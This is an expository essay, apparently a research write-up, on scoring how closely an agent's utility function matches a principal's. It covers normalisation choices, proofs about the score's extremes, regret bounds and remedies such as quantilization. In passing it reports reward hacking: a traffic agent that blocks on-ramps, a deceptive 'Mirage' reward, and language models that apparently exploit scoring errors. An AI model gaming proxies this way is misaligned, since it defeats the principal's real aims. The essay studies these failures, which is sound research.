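Some agents need more than one centre. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for policies that respond to a prompt by choosing among possible answers with certain probabilities. The last step of the proof shows that if two reward functions rank all policies alike, then across the answers to any one prompt, one function must equal a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The constant can differ between prompts because the policy doesn't choose which prompt it receives.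 Suppose a principal assigns 1 and 0 to the two answers to each of two prompts, while an agent assigns 1 and 0 to the answers to the first and 11 and 10 to the answers to the second. They rank all policies alike, but they score 0.33 when a single mean is used as the centre and 1 when each prompt has its own mean.

The norm determines how the score combines many disagreements. Take a principal who finds three outcomes equally good and three equally bad, with utilities 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and two candidates for the job:

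| | Utilities | IA, midrange and largest entry | IA, mean and root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second candidate | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The first candidate assigns the same utility as the principal to every outcome except one. The second ranks the outcomes in the same order as the principal but assigns a much smaller difference in utility between the good and bad outcomes in the middle of its range. The second candidate is closer to the principal under the largest-entry norm, which measures only the worst disagreement, and the first is closer under the root mean square, which includes every disagreement. A principal who fears one serious misjudgement has a reason to use the largest-entry norm, while one who expects to face many different situations has a reason to use the root mean square.

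Philosophers and economists have argued about a similar choice when adding up different people's utilities. A common proposal, the zero-one rule, assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as assigning 0 to the worst option and making the utilities of all options sum to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for giving everyone's utilities the same variance, as dividing by the root mean square does. Their main reason is that this most plausibly gives each person, or each moral theory, an equal say in a joint decision. That reason does not apply to IA, which compares the shapes of two utility functions and involves no joint decision, so the case for the root mean square has to rest on strict convexity and the link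 with correlation.

### Comparing rankings instead of utilities

Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, considered distances between normalised utility functions for use in a recommender system. The system would find the existing user whose preferences were closest to a new user's, and fill in the new user's missing preferences from that person's answers. One of their measures picks a utility function, scaled from 0 to 1, to represent each preference ordering, and takes the Euclidean distance between these functions. They call this "rather ad-hoc", since nothing in the preferences favours one way of choosing the representative functions over another.

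Their alternative is the probability that two people rank two randomly chosen options differently. For outcomes that are certain, this is the share of pairs on which they conflict, and if neither person has ties, it is the same as Kendall's distance between their rankings. The first car and its passenger conflict on four of the six pairs of outcomes, counting the pair that only the passenger finds equally good, while the second car and its passenger conflict on one of the six. Subtracting these shares from 1 gives 1/3 and 5/6, which happen to match the scores under the largest-entry norm.

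The agreement is a coincidence, as the pair with utilities 1, 0.9, 0 and 1, 0.1, 0 shows. They conflict on no pair of outcomes, so their rank distance is zero. Spearman's footrule, which is half the sum of the differences in rank, also gives them a distance of zero. It can also give two rankings the same distance from a third when one conflicts with it on more pairs. In an example from Ha and Haddawy, Xaviera likes a blues pub best, then a film, then basketball. Zelda has the reverse order. Yvette also puts basketball first, but agrees with Xaviera that the pub beats the film. The footrule places Yvette and Zelda equally far from Xaviera, at the maximum distance, although Yvette conflicts with her on 2/3 of the pairs and Zelda on all of them.

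Ha and Haddawy repair the first defect by drawing random lotteries instead of random outcomes. If every lottery over the three outcomes is equally likely, the pair with the same order but different preferences disagree on about 27% of comparisons. This measure is zero only for identical preferences over lotteries, and it needs no centre or norm. Calculating it exactly means finding a volume in a space with almost twice as many dimensions as there are outcomes, which is generally intractable, so Ha and Haddawy estimate it from random samples. In *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013) report that a film recommender made more accurate suggestions with the version for certain outcomes than with Pearson's correlation, but the test was about predicting taste in films, where nobody delegates a decision.

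Back took a more abstract approach in *Concepts of similarity for utility functions* (1986), defining a topology on utility functions and matching it to a topology on preference relations. A topology determines when a sequence of preferences approaches a limit. Back's topology can handle people who choose from different sets of options, while IA cannot because it compares utilities outcome by outcome. But many different distances are compatible with the same topology, so it does not determine whether one agent is twice as far from the principal as another. It also does not provide a point of greatest disagreement from which to start a scale.

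### Which outcomes count, and how much

Every numerical measure so far depends on which outcomes are listed, and all except the largest-entry norm also depend on how they are weighted. The calculations for the two cars weighted all four outcomes equally. One could instead weight each outcome by its probability. Players who pursue their own interests will never reach some outcomes, and a disagreement about an outcome that will never happen seems harmless.

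Sourbut and colleagues reject weighting outcomes by their probability because that probability depends on the agents' capability, and they want a measure of alignment that does not. The two-car game supports their objection. If both cars choose by tossing a coin, each has a capability of 0.5 and all four outcomes are equally likely, so the scores are 0.24 and 0.90 as before. If the cars become better planners and each takes route A with probability 0.9, their capability rises to 0.9. Weighted by the new probabilities, the scores become 0.30 and 0.85, although nobody's preferences have changed. If both cars plan perfectly, AA is certain and has all the weight. With only one outcome to compare, every player counts as indifferent and both pairs get a perfect score.

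They add that principal and agent can disagree about outcomes that never occur, and that the players' strategies are generally unknown in advance. They therefore give every outcome some weight. This rules out weights of zero but doesn't settle what the weights should be. With equal weights, the score depends on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose the middle outcome is a middling report that can appear in either of two typefaces, and neither player cares which. Listing the two versions as separate outcomes lowers the score of the players with utilities 1, 0.9, 0 and 1, 0.1, 0 from 0.58 to 0.51. Listing two versions of the good report instead raises it to 0.62. Drawing lotteries at random from the longer list would also change Ha and Haddawy's measure.

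Copying an outcome does not affect the largest-entry norm, because a copy changes neither the midrange nor the largest gap. These two players score 0.2 however many typefaces there are. With the root mean square, the measurer can restore the score of 0.58 by dividing the original outcome's weight between it and its copies, but must then decide what counts as a copy. If the principal slightly prefers one typeface, the two reports are different outcomes, and a rule that merges only exact copies would double their combined weight.

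Adding new outcomes can matter far more, and no choice of norm prevents this. Suppose the first car gains a third option, driving into the sea, which is worth −100 to both the car and its passenger whatever the second car does. Their score rises from 0.24 to 0.98 with the root mean square, and from 0.33 to 0.95 with the largest-entry norm, although they disagree about the original four outcomes exactly as before. The high score correctly reflects their agreement about nearly every gamble with a substantial risk of drowning. But it is of little use to a passenger who knows the car will avoid the sea and wants to know which road it will take.

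Ha and colleagues call the choice of which alternatives to include "a subtle issue". Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also address it. They prefer to normalise across all the sets of options a decision-maker might face, weighted by their prior probability, partly because normalising within each decision separately can produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. A principal comparing candidates can at least fix one list of outcomes and one set of weights before looking at them. Declaring the weights in advance, as Farzulla requires, keeps them independent of how well each candidate plays. Because scores depend on the list, a score of 0.9 from one list and a score of 0.8 from another do not show which agent is better aligned.

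## When the score reaches its maximum and its minimum

Sourbut and colleagues prove that IA is 1 if and only if agent and principal rank all combinations of mixed strategies in the same order, and 0 if and only if they rank them in opposite orders. These two scores mean the same thing under every norm and set of weights that the paper allows, as long as the list of outcomes stays fixed, but the meaning of a score such as 0.8 depends on the norm and the weights. The proof for the minimum needs more than the proof for the maximum, which needs very little, and the result has an exception when both players are indifferent between all outcomes.

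### Why only identical preferences score 1

If the agent and principal rank everything alike, the uniqueness theorem implies that û is a positive affine transformation of u, so the two functions have the same normalised form. The difference û_ν − u_ν is therefore 0 for every outcome, so its length is 0 and IA = 1 − ½·0 = 1.

If IA = 1, then m(û_ν − u_ν) = 0. Since m is 0 only for a list of zeros, the normalised functions agree on every outcome. By Lemma 1, the players rank everything the same way.

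Going from preferences to the score requires the difficult part of the representation theorem, that two functions with the same ranking can differ only in zero point and unit. The converse requires only the easy part, that changing the zero point and unit does not change the ranking.

### Why only opposite preferences score 0

Suppose the players rank everything in opposite orders and neither is indifferent between all outcomes. Then −u ranks everything as the principal does, so û = −a·u + b for some positive a. Adler and colleagues proved this for opponents in finite games, and Khan and colleagues extend it to infinite sets of strategies with a short argument. If we plot one player's utility against the other's, two combinations of strategies with different utilities fix a line. Any third combination must lie on that line, because the finite result covers a game built from these three.

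If c(−u) = −c(u), the centre of −a·u + b is −a·c(u) + b. Subtracting this centre from the function leaves −a·(u − c(u)), whose length is a times that of u − c(u), so dividing by the length gives û_ν = −u_ν. The difference between the normalised functions is then −2u_ν, which has length 2, so IA = 1 − ½·2 = 0.

For the other direction, suppose IA = 0, so that û_ν − u_ν has length 2. This difference is the sum of û_ν and −u_ν, each of which has length at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the sum can have length 2 only if both have length exactly 1. Their midpoint is half the sum, so it also has length 1. But under a strictly convex norm, the midpoint of two different lists of length 1 has length less than 1. So û_ν and −u_ν are the same list, and the players' preferences are opposite.

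The appendix to Sourbut and colleagues' paper states strict convexity too strongly. Its definition requires the average of any two different lists to be shorter than the average of their lengths. No norm satisfies this, because a list of length 1 and its double have an average of length 1.5, which is also the average of their lengths. The proof uses only the weaker, standard form of strict convexity, so the result stands.

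The condition on the centre matters too. Suppose a principal assigns utilities of −1, 0 and 1 to a bad, a middling and a good report, and the measurer uses the minimum as the centre and the root mean square as the norm. An agent with exactly opposite preferences then scores 0.37. This isn't the lowest score, because an agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, which wants a bad report but is indifferent between the other two, scores 0.29.

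### Outcomes with no weight

The proof for the maximum assumed that only a list of zeros has length 0. This is false if some outcome has a weight of zero, because a list that is nonzero only at that outcome also has length 0.

The second car and its passenger disagree only over AB. If AB has no weight and the other three outcomes have equal weights, their score rises from 0.90 to 1. But the car would still exchange AB for a 40% chance of BA and a 60% chance of BB, which the passenger considers worse than AB. The score would stay at 1 even if the passenger's payoff for AB were −1,000 instead of 3. With these weights, a perfect score guarantees only that the two agree about lotteries that never lead to AB.

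Any positive weight, however small, restores the theorem. If AB has a weight of one in a million, the car and its passenger (with the original payoffs) score about 0.9998, which is less than 1, as the theorem requires, but by a margin few people would notice.

It is easy to give an outcome zero weight by accident, because a score calculated from a sample ignores any outcome the sample missed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this danger. A reward function assigns a number to each step of a task. To measure the distance between two reward functions, the paper first removes some differences that cannot affect which behaviour is best, then calculates √((1 − r)/2), which equals 1 − IA.

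In their simulated maze, a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a certain spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The spot is far from where the point starts, on the other side of the wall. They then estimated its distance from the true reward using steps from three sources:

| Source of the steps | Estimated distance | Equivalent score |
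|---|---|---|
| An expert's runs | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| Random movement | 0.017 | 0.98 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.60 |

The expert heads for the goal and is very unlikely to pass the spot. On the expert's steps, the estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward was the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of all plausible steps, without giving weight to physically impossible ones. The mixture of expert and random moves did this well because the expert's moves often took the point around the wall and the random moves took it away from the usual path.

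Sampling can also hide perfect agreement. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) estimated distances between reward functions for a simulated task of reaching a target, using the Euclidean length. The estimated distance between two functions that rank all behaviour alike was 0.90, when it should have been 0. For a function and its exact negative, the estimate was 1.71 instead of 2. As IA scores, these would be 0.55 instead of 1 and 0.15 instead of 0.

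They suggest that the estimates are too large because every error adds to the distance. That fits the first pair, but the estimate for the second pair is too small. A more likely explanation is that independent errors in two functions weaken any correlation between them, whether positive or negative, which would move both estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated functions. With noisy estimates, a principal should not expect a score of exactly 1 or 0, even when the preferences warrant one.

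### Norms with flat parts

Strict convexity affects only the minimum. Under the largest-entry norm, which is not strictly convex, opposite preferences still score 0, but some other preferences do too. If the principal's utilities for the bad, middling and good reports are (−1, 0, 1), the opposite preferences are (1, 0, −1), and the largest difference between the two is 2. Sourbut and colleagues point out that the largest difference from (1, 1, −1) is also 2, so an agent with these utilities also scores 0, although it values the middling report as highly as the bad one.

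The proof fails at the step about midpoints. The principal's list is (−1, 0, 1) and the negative of this agent's list is (−1, −1, 1). Their midpoint is (−1, −½, 1), whose largest entry is still 1. The two lists lie on a flat part of the surface formed by all lists of length 1.

When the centre is the midrange, a player's best outcome always has a normalised utility of 1 and the worst always has −1. Two players therefore score 0 whenever one player's best outcome is the other's worst, however much they agree about the other outcomes. Suppose a principal assigns a hundred outcomes the utilities 0, 1, 2, ..., 99. An agent assigns the same utilities, except that the principal's worst outcome gets 99 instead of 0. They score 0 under the largest-entry norm and 0.83 under the root mean square.

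### Different norms for normalising and comparing

If the measurer normalises with one norm and compares with another, some preferences can appear worse than the opposite ones.

Suppose the measurer normalises lists by their largest entry but compares them by Euclidean distance. The distance from (−1, 0, 1) to its opposite is √(4 + 0 + 4), or about 2.83, while the distance to (1, 1, −1) is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Normalising by the largest entry leaves lists with different Euclidean lengths, and one with a greater length can be further away. The formula for IA would give negative scores here. Dividing the distance by a larger number would remove the negative scores, but the opposite preferences would still score higher than (1, 1, −1).

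Swapping the two norms causes the same problem. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the Euclidean length turns a principal's utilities of 1, 0 and −1 into 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The largest difference between these and the opposite preferences is 1.41. An agent with utilities of −2, 1 and 1, which dislikes the principal's favourite outcome and is indifferent between the other two, becomes (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). Its largest difference from the principal is 1.52, so it appears more misaligned than an agent with the opposite preferences.

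The choice of norm does not affect when the score reaches its maximum, since every norm gives length 0 only to a list of zeros. A principal who only wants to recognise perfect agreement can therefore use any norm for each step.

### Indifferent players

An indifferent player scores 0.5 with anyone who has preferences. This fits the theorem, because a ranking in which everything ties neither matches nor reverses a ranking with strict preferences.

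Two indifferent players are at distance 0 from each other and score 1, as the theorem requires for players who rank everything alike. But their rankings are also opposite, because reversing a ranking in which everything ties leaves it unchanged, so the theorem would also require a score of 0. Sourbut and colleagues assume at this point in their proof that neither normalised function is zero, but they leave the assumption out of their statement of the result. The claim about the minimum is correct once it excludes pairs in which both players are indifferent.

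On a plot of one player's utility against the other's, identical preferences give a rising line and a score of 1, and opposite preferences give a falling line and a score of 0. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* adds the case where one player has no preferences, which gives a horizontal or vertical line and a score of 0.5. If both players are indifferent, the plot is a single point. A game with only two outcomes always falls under one of these cases, so no other score is possible.

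Two indifferent players get a perfect score, but tiny independent errors in measuring their utilities can change it greatly, because normalisation scales the errors up to the size of ordinary preferences. With many outcomes, the two would then usually score about 0.29, like any pair with unrelated preferences.

Another way to handle indifference is to measure the angle between the two centred utility functions. Skalse and colleagues mention this option, setting the angle to 90 degrees when only one player is indifferent and 0 degrees when both are. The angle is 0 degrees only for identical preferences and, among players who have preferences, 180 degrees only for opposite ones. Both halves of the theorem therefore hold, even though the angle does not come from a norm. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that measures without norms can meet their requirements.

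On a scale from 1 at 0 degrees to 0 at 180 degrees, the first car and its passenger score 0.45, and the second pair scores 0.94. Unrelated preferences score 0.5, the same as indifference, so this scale, unlike IA, does not distinguish an agent with unrelated aims from one with no aims.

### Whether the minimum should mean opposition

Sourbut and colleagues require that the lowest score occur only when preferences are opposite, and strict convexity and matching norms help meet this requirement. One reason to accept it is that opposite preferences leave nothing to bargain over. Two players whose preferences are not exactly opposite always rank some pair of lotteries the same way. For example, the principal with utilities (−1, 0, 1) and the agent with (1, 1, −1) both prefer a guaranteed middling report to a 60% chance of a bad one and a 40% chance of a good one. Under the largest-entry norm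 they still get the lowest score, 0, so the principal cannot tell from the score whether a deal is possible.

A designer who can edit an agent's payoffs has another reason to want a score of 0 to mean opposite preferences, because reversing the sign of every payoff would then turn the worst possible agent into a perfect one. This can fail under the largest-entry norm, where reversing (1, 1, −1) gives (−1, −1, 1), which scores only 0.5 with the principal.

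Sourbut and colleagues describe the requirement as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend." If A and B score 0, and B and C score 0, then A and C must have identical preferences and score 1. Without strict convexity, three players can score 0 in every pairing, as players with utilities (−1, 0, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0) do under the largest-entry norm.

The case against the requirement is that a principal may care more about damage than about opposition. An agent with exactly opposite preferences chooses the worst available option for the principal in every decision, but in a single decision other agents can do just as much damage. Given a free choice among the three reports, an agent with utilities of 1, −1 and 0.9 also chooses the bad one. It scores 0.28 with the root mean square and 0 with the largest-entry norm, and the 0 seems a better warning. In the two-car game, the first car scores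 0.24 and takes route A, as it would if its preferences were opposite to its passenger's.

The largest-entry norm does not reliably measure damage either. An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and −1 also scores 0 with this principal, because the agent most dislikes the good report. But if it could choose freely, it would deliver the middling one.

Gleave and colleagues drop the requirement more completely in a second distance, which they built as a baseline. Applied to utility functions, it shifts and rescales the agent's function to bring it as close as possible to the principal's, then divides the remaining gap by the gap an indifferent agent would leave. If the gaps are measured by root mean square, a function that correlates negatively with the principal's comes closest when it is shrunk almost to zero, so its agent ends up as far away as an indifferent one. Subtracting this distance from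 1 would give the two cars scores of 0 and 0.80.

A measure may acceptably give the same score to a learned reward function that is unrelated to the true reward and one that opposes it, since both are useless for training. But a principal who has to choose between an indifferent agent and a saboteur needs a measure that separates them. IA is 0.5 for the indifferent agent and 0 for the saboteur.

Giving up strict convexity seems to do little harm when a distance is used to predict losses. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random decision problems and checked how well various distances tracked the regret from pursuing one function instead of the other. The correlation with regret was 0.856 when both steps used the Euclidean length, and 0.873 when they used the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is not strictly convex. Under that sum, an agent scores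 the same as one with exactly opposite preferences if no outcome is above average for both players or below average for both.

The difference between 0.856 and 0.873 is small, and Skalse and colleagues regard their experiments as indicative only. A correlation over all pairs also doesn't show how well either norm handles pairs that are nearly opposed. But Sourbut and colleagues note that their limits on a principal's losses also hold for measures with weaker properties, so a principal who wants such a limit doesn't need a measure whose lowest score means opposition.

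## What a score near the maximum guarantees

A score of 0.99 means that the agent and principal almost agree. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principal's regret, which is how much it could lose by handing the decision to the agent. Their general result covers several agents that affect one another and includes terms for how well they cooperate. With one principal and one agent that gets the outcome it likes best, the limit depends only on the score, the size of the principal's utility function and a constant, K.

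### From the score to a limit on regret

Let b be the principal's best outcome and a the agent's favourite, so that the regret is û(b) − û(a). Let d be the distance m(û_ν − u_ν) between the normalised utility functions, which equals 2(1 − IA), and let K be a constant large enough that the gap at any single outcome is at most K·d. Then

û_ν(b) ≤ u_ν(b) + K·d and û_ν(a) ≥ u_ν(a) − K·d

Subtracting the second from the first gives

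û_ν(b) − û_ν(a) ≤ u_ν(b) − u_ν(a) + 2K·d

Since a is the agent's favourite, u_ν(b) − u_ν(a) is at most zero and can be dropped. Normalisation divided the principal's utilities by their size, m̂ = m(û − c(û)), so multiplying by m̂ restores the original units. Replacing d with 2(1 − IA) then gives

regret ≤ 4K·m̂·(1 − IA)

If the agent gets something worse than its favourite, the limit rises by at most the agent's loss, converted into the principal's units.

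K is 2 for four equally weighted outcomes and the root mean square. Suppose the second car in the two-car game could choose both cars' routes. Its score is 0.90 and the size of its passenger's utility function is 2.12, so the passenger's regret is at most 1.7. Every other outcome is at least 3 worse for the passenger than their favourite, BA, so this limit is enough to prove that the car would choose BA. For the first car and its passenger, the limit is 4.3. That passenger's best and worst outcomes differ by only 2, so the limit does not rule out any outcome.

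### Why more outcomes weaken the limit

Multiplying the distance, which is an average gap, by K gives an upper limit on the gap at any single outcome. Suppose two normalised utility functions differ by g at one of N equally weighted outcomes and agree everywhere else. The mean squared gap is g²/N, so the distance is g/√N, and the gap is √N times the distance. No gap can be more than √N times the distance, so K = √N, which is 10 for a hundred outcomes and 1,000 for a million.

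With the ordinary Euclidean length, K is 1, but m̂ is √N times as large, so the limit stays the same. The factor of 4 is somewhat larger than necessary, because the gaps at a and b cannot both be as large as the whole distance allows. Accounting for this reduces the factor to about 2.8 for the root mean square, but √N remains. Sourbut and colleagues also found in their simulations that their general limit became looser in larger games.

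Now suppose there are a million outcomes. Agent and principal both assign +1 to half of them and −1 to the other half, except for one outcome that the agent values at +10 and the principal at −10. Their utilities have a correlation of 0.9998, which gives a score of 0.99. The agent picks the exceptional outcome, so the principal gets −10 when it could have had +1. Its regret is 11, the largest possible in this example. The limit on regret is 4 × 1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 40, which is correct but uninformative because regret could never exceed 11 anyway.

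The disagreement can be less extreme. With a million outcomes, an agent that values one of the bad outcomes at 1.01 instead of −1, and agrees with the principal about all the others, scores 0.999 and still picks an outcome that the principal considers as bad as any. Such an agent scores 0.99 with ten thousand outcomes and 0.90 with a hundred. A score of 0.99 is therefore strong evidence when there are a hundred outcomes, where it limits this principal's regret to 0.4 out of a possible 2, but weak evidence when there are a million.

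*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies errors of this kind on a scale where 1 is the best imaginable value. It proves that if the principal gives no state of the world a 1, an agent's error about a single state can be enough to cause the worst possible result. If the principal gives some states a 1, the worst result usually requires the agent to be wrong about all of those states and one more, because it cannot rate a bad state higher than 1.

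In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with the principal about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With four outcomes, IA would be 0.25, a clear warning. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so an error about one setting would hardly affect the score. Cross and colleagues prove that such agents exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

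Counting the pairs of outcomes that the two parties rank differently doesn't solve the problem. In the million-outcome case with the exceptional outcome, they agree on 99.9998% of pairs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no bound on regret based on pairwise error can hold for all problems.

### Low scores with good results

A low score can also be misleading. Suppose the principal assigns utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 to three outcomes, and the agent assigns 1, 0 and 0.9. Their preferences score 0.18, below the 0.29 for unrelated preferences. But both prefer the first outcome, so if the agent can choose any of the three, the principal's regret is zero.

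This depends on the first outcome being available. If it isn't, the agent picks the third and the principal loses 0.9. The low score reflects a real disagreement that doesn't show when the agent can choose any outcome. A high score means that the two parties would agree about most comparisons between outcomes, but an agent that maximises utility picks the outcome it ranks highest, and the score contains very little information about that outcome.

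### How often the worst case happens

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) examines a similar problem in robotics. Researchers test several control programs on a real robot and in a simulator, then report the correlation between the two sets of results. If a developer uses the simulator to choose a program for each task, the simulator's scores correspond to the agent's utilities, and the real success rates correspond to the principal's.

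Viola calculates the largest loss in success rate that each published correlation allows. With n programs, a correlation of r limits the loss only if 1 − r² is below 2.92/n, so a correlation of 0.9 sets no limit when there are more than fifteen programs. None of the 51 correlations, which come from eleven papers, guarantees a success rate within five percentage points of the best. The highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points.

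Actual losses were often much smaller than the results allowed. For one simulator with a correlation of 0.785, the results allowed a loss of 44.7 points, but choosing by its scores lost only 1.2. Choosing by the scores of another simulator, with a correlation of 0.45, lost 41.5 points. Removing options also increased the loss, as in the example with three outcomes. Choosing by one simulator's scores lost 1.7 points per task when six programs were available, but 14.2 when only the least favourable pair was available for each task.

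Viola also added random errors to real results and found that as the errors shrank, the limit went from 31 to 180 times the average regret. Small random errors mostly swap options that are almost equally good, which adds little regret. The worst case requires a large error exactly where it does the most harm.

Whether to expect such an error depends on how errors are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes light-tailed discrepancies, where very large errors are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are less rare. It gives an example of heavy-tailed discrepancies in which pursuing the wrong measure too hard harms the real goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that light-tailed errors do no such harm if they are independent of true utility. But it notes that small reward models, which are trained to predict human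 judgements, cause this harm in practice even though their scores appear light-tailed. It suggests that this happens because the errors are not independent, since the features that make a model overrate an answer may also make the answer bad.

Searching harder for a high score can lead to worse results. In *Fidelity Regret* (2026), language models proposed designs, and each design received an imperfect score. Average regret rose from 0.60 after one round of refinement to 0.74 after five, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It rose only when the models could see the scores, which suggests that they were learning to exploit the scores' errors.

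### Scoring by the largest gap

One remedy is to use the largest-entry norm, for which K is 1 however many outcomes there are. With the midrange as the centre, IA is one minus the largest gap between the two parties' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's favourite outcome is worth 1 to the agent, so it is worth at least IA to the principal. An agent that scores 0.9 therefore gets the principal at least 90% of the way from its worst outcome to its best. If some outcomes are unavailable, the gaps at the agent's choice and at the principal's best available outcome can add up, and the principal may lose up to 20% of its range compared with that best available outcome.

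In the million-outcome case, the score falls from 0.99 to 0 because the agent's favourite outcome is the principal's worst. Work on language models supports using the largest error. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one it rates highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on this method's regret that grows with the reward model's largest error.

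The drawback is that computing the score requires finding the largest gap, and a random sample of 10,000 outcomes has only a 1% chance of including the exceptional one. The norm also gives harmless disagreements low scores. For example, the pair with utilities of 1, 0.9, 0 and 1, 0, 0.9 scores 0.1.

### Giving dangerous outcomes more weight

A principal who suspects a particular outcome can keep using the root mean square but give that outcome more weight. If the exceptional outcome gets 1% of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the correlation drops to zero and the score drops to 0.29.

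This works only for dangers the principal can identify. Looking for outcomes it considers terrible would not expose the agent that overvalues one of half a million ordinary bad outcomes. Extra weight on some outcomes also leaves less for the others. K is one divided by the square root of the smallest weight, so it is lowest when all weights are equal. Putting 90% of the weight on a thousand suspected outcomes would raise K from 1,000 to about 3,200. This would make the score more sensitive to the suspected dangers but weaken its guarantee about all other outcomes.

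### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The remaining remedy changes the agent's behaviour, not the score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might perform, and picks at random from the top few per cent as ranked by its utility function.

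If the base distribution makes all million outcomes equally likely, an agent that picks from its top 1% chooses among 10,000 outcomes. One of these is the exceptional outcome and the rest are worth +1 to the principal, so the principal's expected regret is 0.0011 instead of 11.

This result holds because picking from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, a property Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The average gap between the utility functions is therefore at most 1/√q times the distance d, so 1/√q replaces K. For the top 1%, the factor is 10 instead of 1,000. The principal loses at most 4 × 10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.4 compared with a random pick from the principal's own top 1%.

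Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a similar guarantee for any agent that stays close to a base policy, a rule of behaviour for which the correlation r is known. Let g be the agent's improvement over the base policy by its own measure, in standard deviations. The true improvement, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r)·[g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is 0 for the base policy and 99 for an agent that picks evenly from the top 1%, where the formula guarantees about 0.8. For an agent that always picks the exceptional outcome, χ² is almost a million and the formula guarantees only −10, which is what the principal actually gets.

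The experiments covered five simulated settings. In one, an agent controlled some of the cars on a road and was rewarded for average speed, while the true aim was to shorten everyone's journey. The agent learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. Its true reward was −57,000, compared with −2,300 for ordinary driving. With a penalty on χ², the true reward improved to −1,150. In all five settings, optimising the flawed reward gave worse results than the base policy when there was no penalty, and better results than the base policy with the best version of the penalty.

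*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) goes further by training the agent for the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, just as outcomes with zero weight do not affect a score.

These methods depend on a good base distribution. A quantilizer's guarantee also requires an upper limit on the benefits that its utility function leaves out. Carey shows that without this limit, a few actions with enormous hidden benefits could make the base distribution look acceptable on average even though other actions do enormous hidden harm, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful ones. In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that fully optimised a flawed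 reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one task, and did somewhat worse on the other two.

The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the exceptional outcome has a 63% chance of picking it at least once in 10,000 decisions, which matters if the damage is permanent.

Restricting an agent also makes its results worse when its preferences are right. If one outcome in a million is far better than the rest, a perfectly aligned agent that picks at random from its top 1% will find it only once in 10,000 attempts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a flawed objective causes a catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount still produces valuable results. The right amount depends on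 how flawed the objective is, which a score of 0.99 over a million outcomes leaves largely undetermined.

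## Measuring the agent's choices instead of its preferences

An agent whose preferences score 0.99 for alignment with its principal's can still choose the outcome the principal likes least, and one that scores 0.18 can choose the outcome the principal likes best. A principal who cares only about what the agent does might therefore measure the agent's choices instead of its preferences.

One measure of this kind came out of a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. In *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form* (Turner, 2021), the AI researcher Alex Turner asked for a number for how aligned two players in a game are. He wanted it to be lowest for constant-sum games and highest for common-payoff games, and asked how to score the games in between. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. In a common-payoff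 game, both players get the same payoff in every outcome.

Turner, who also worked with Jacob Stavrianos on a measure based on the welfare of all the players, wanted the number not to depend on the zero or unit of each player's utility. It did not have to be symmetric. The example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, it seems reasonable to call the cooperator aligned with the defector but not the defector with the cooperator.

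### Kosoy's coefficient

Vanessa Kosoy's answer compares what the agent did for the principal with the worst and the best it could have done. Let û be the principal's expected utility from the strategies that everyone is actually playing. Keep the other players' strategies fixed, and let min û and max û be the lowest and highest expected utilities that the agent could give the principal by changing its own strategy. Then

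coefficient = (û − min û) / (max û − min û)

The coefficient is 0 if the agent does the worst it can for the principal and 1 if it does the best it can. Adding a constant to the principal's utilities or multiplying them by a positive number does not change it. The agent's utility function does not appear in the formula. Turner accepted the coefficient as a solution and saw this absence as an advantage.

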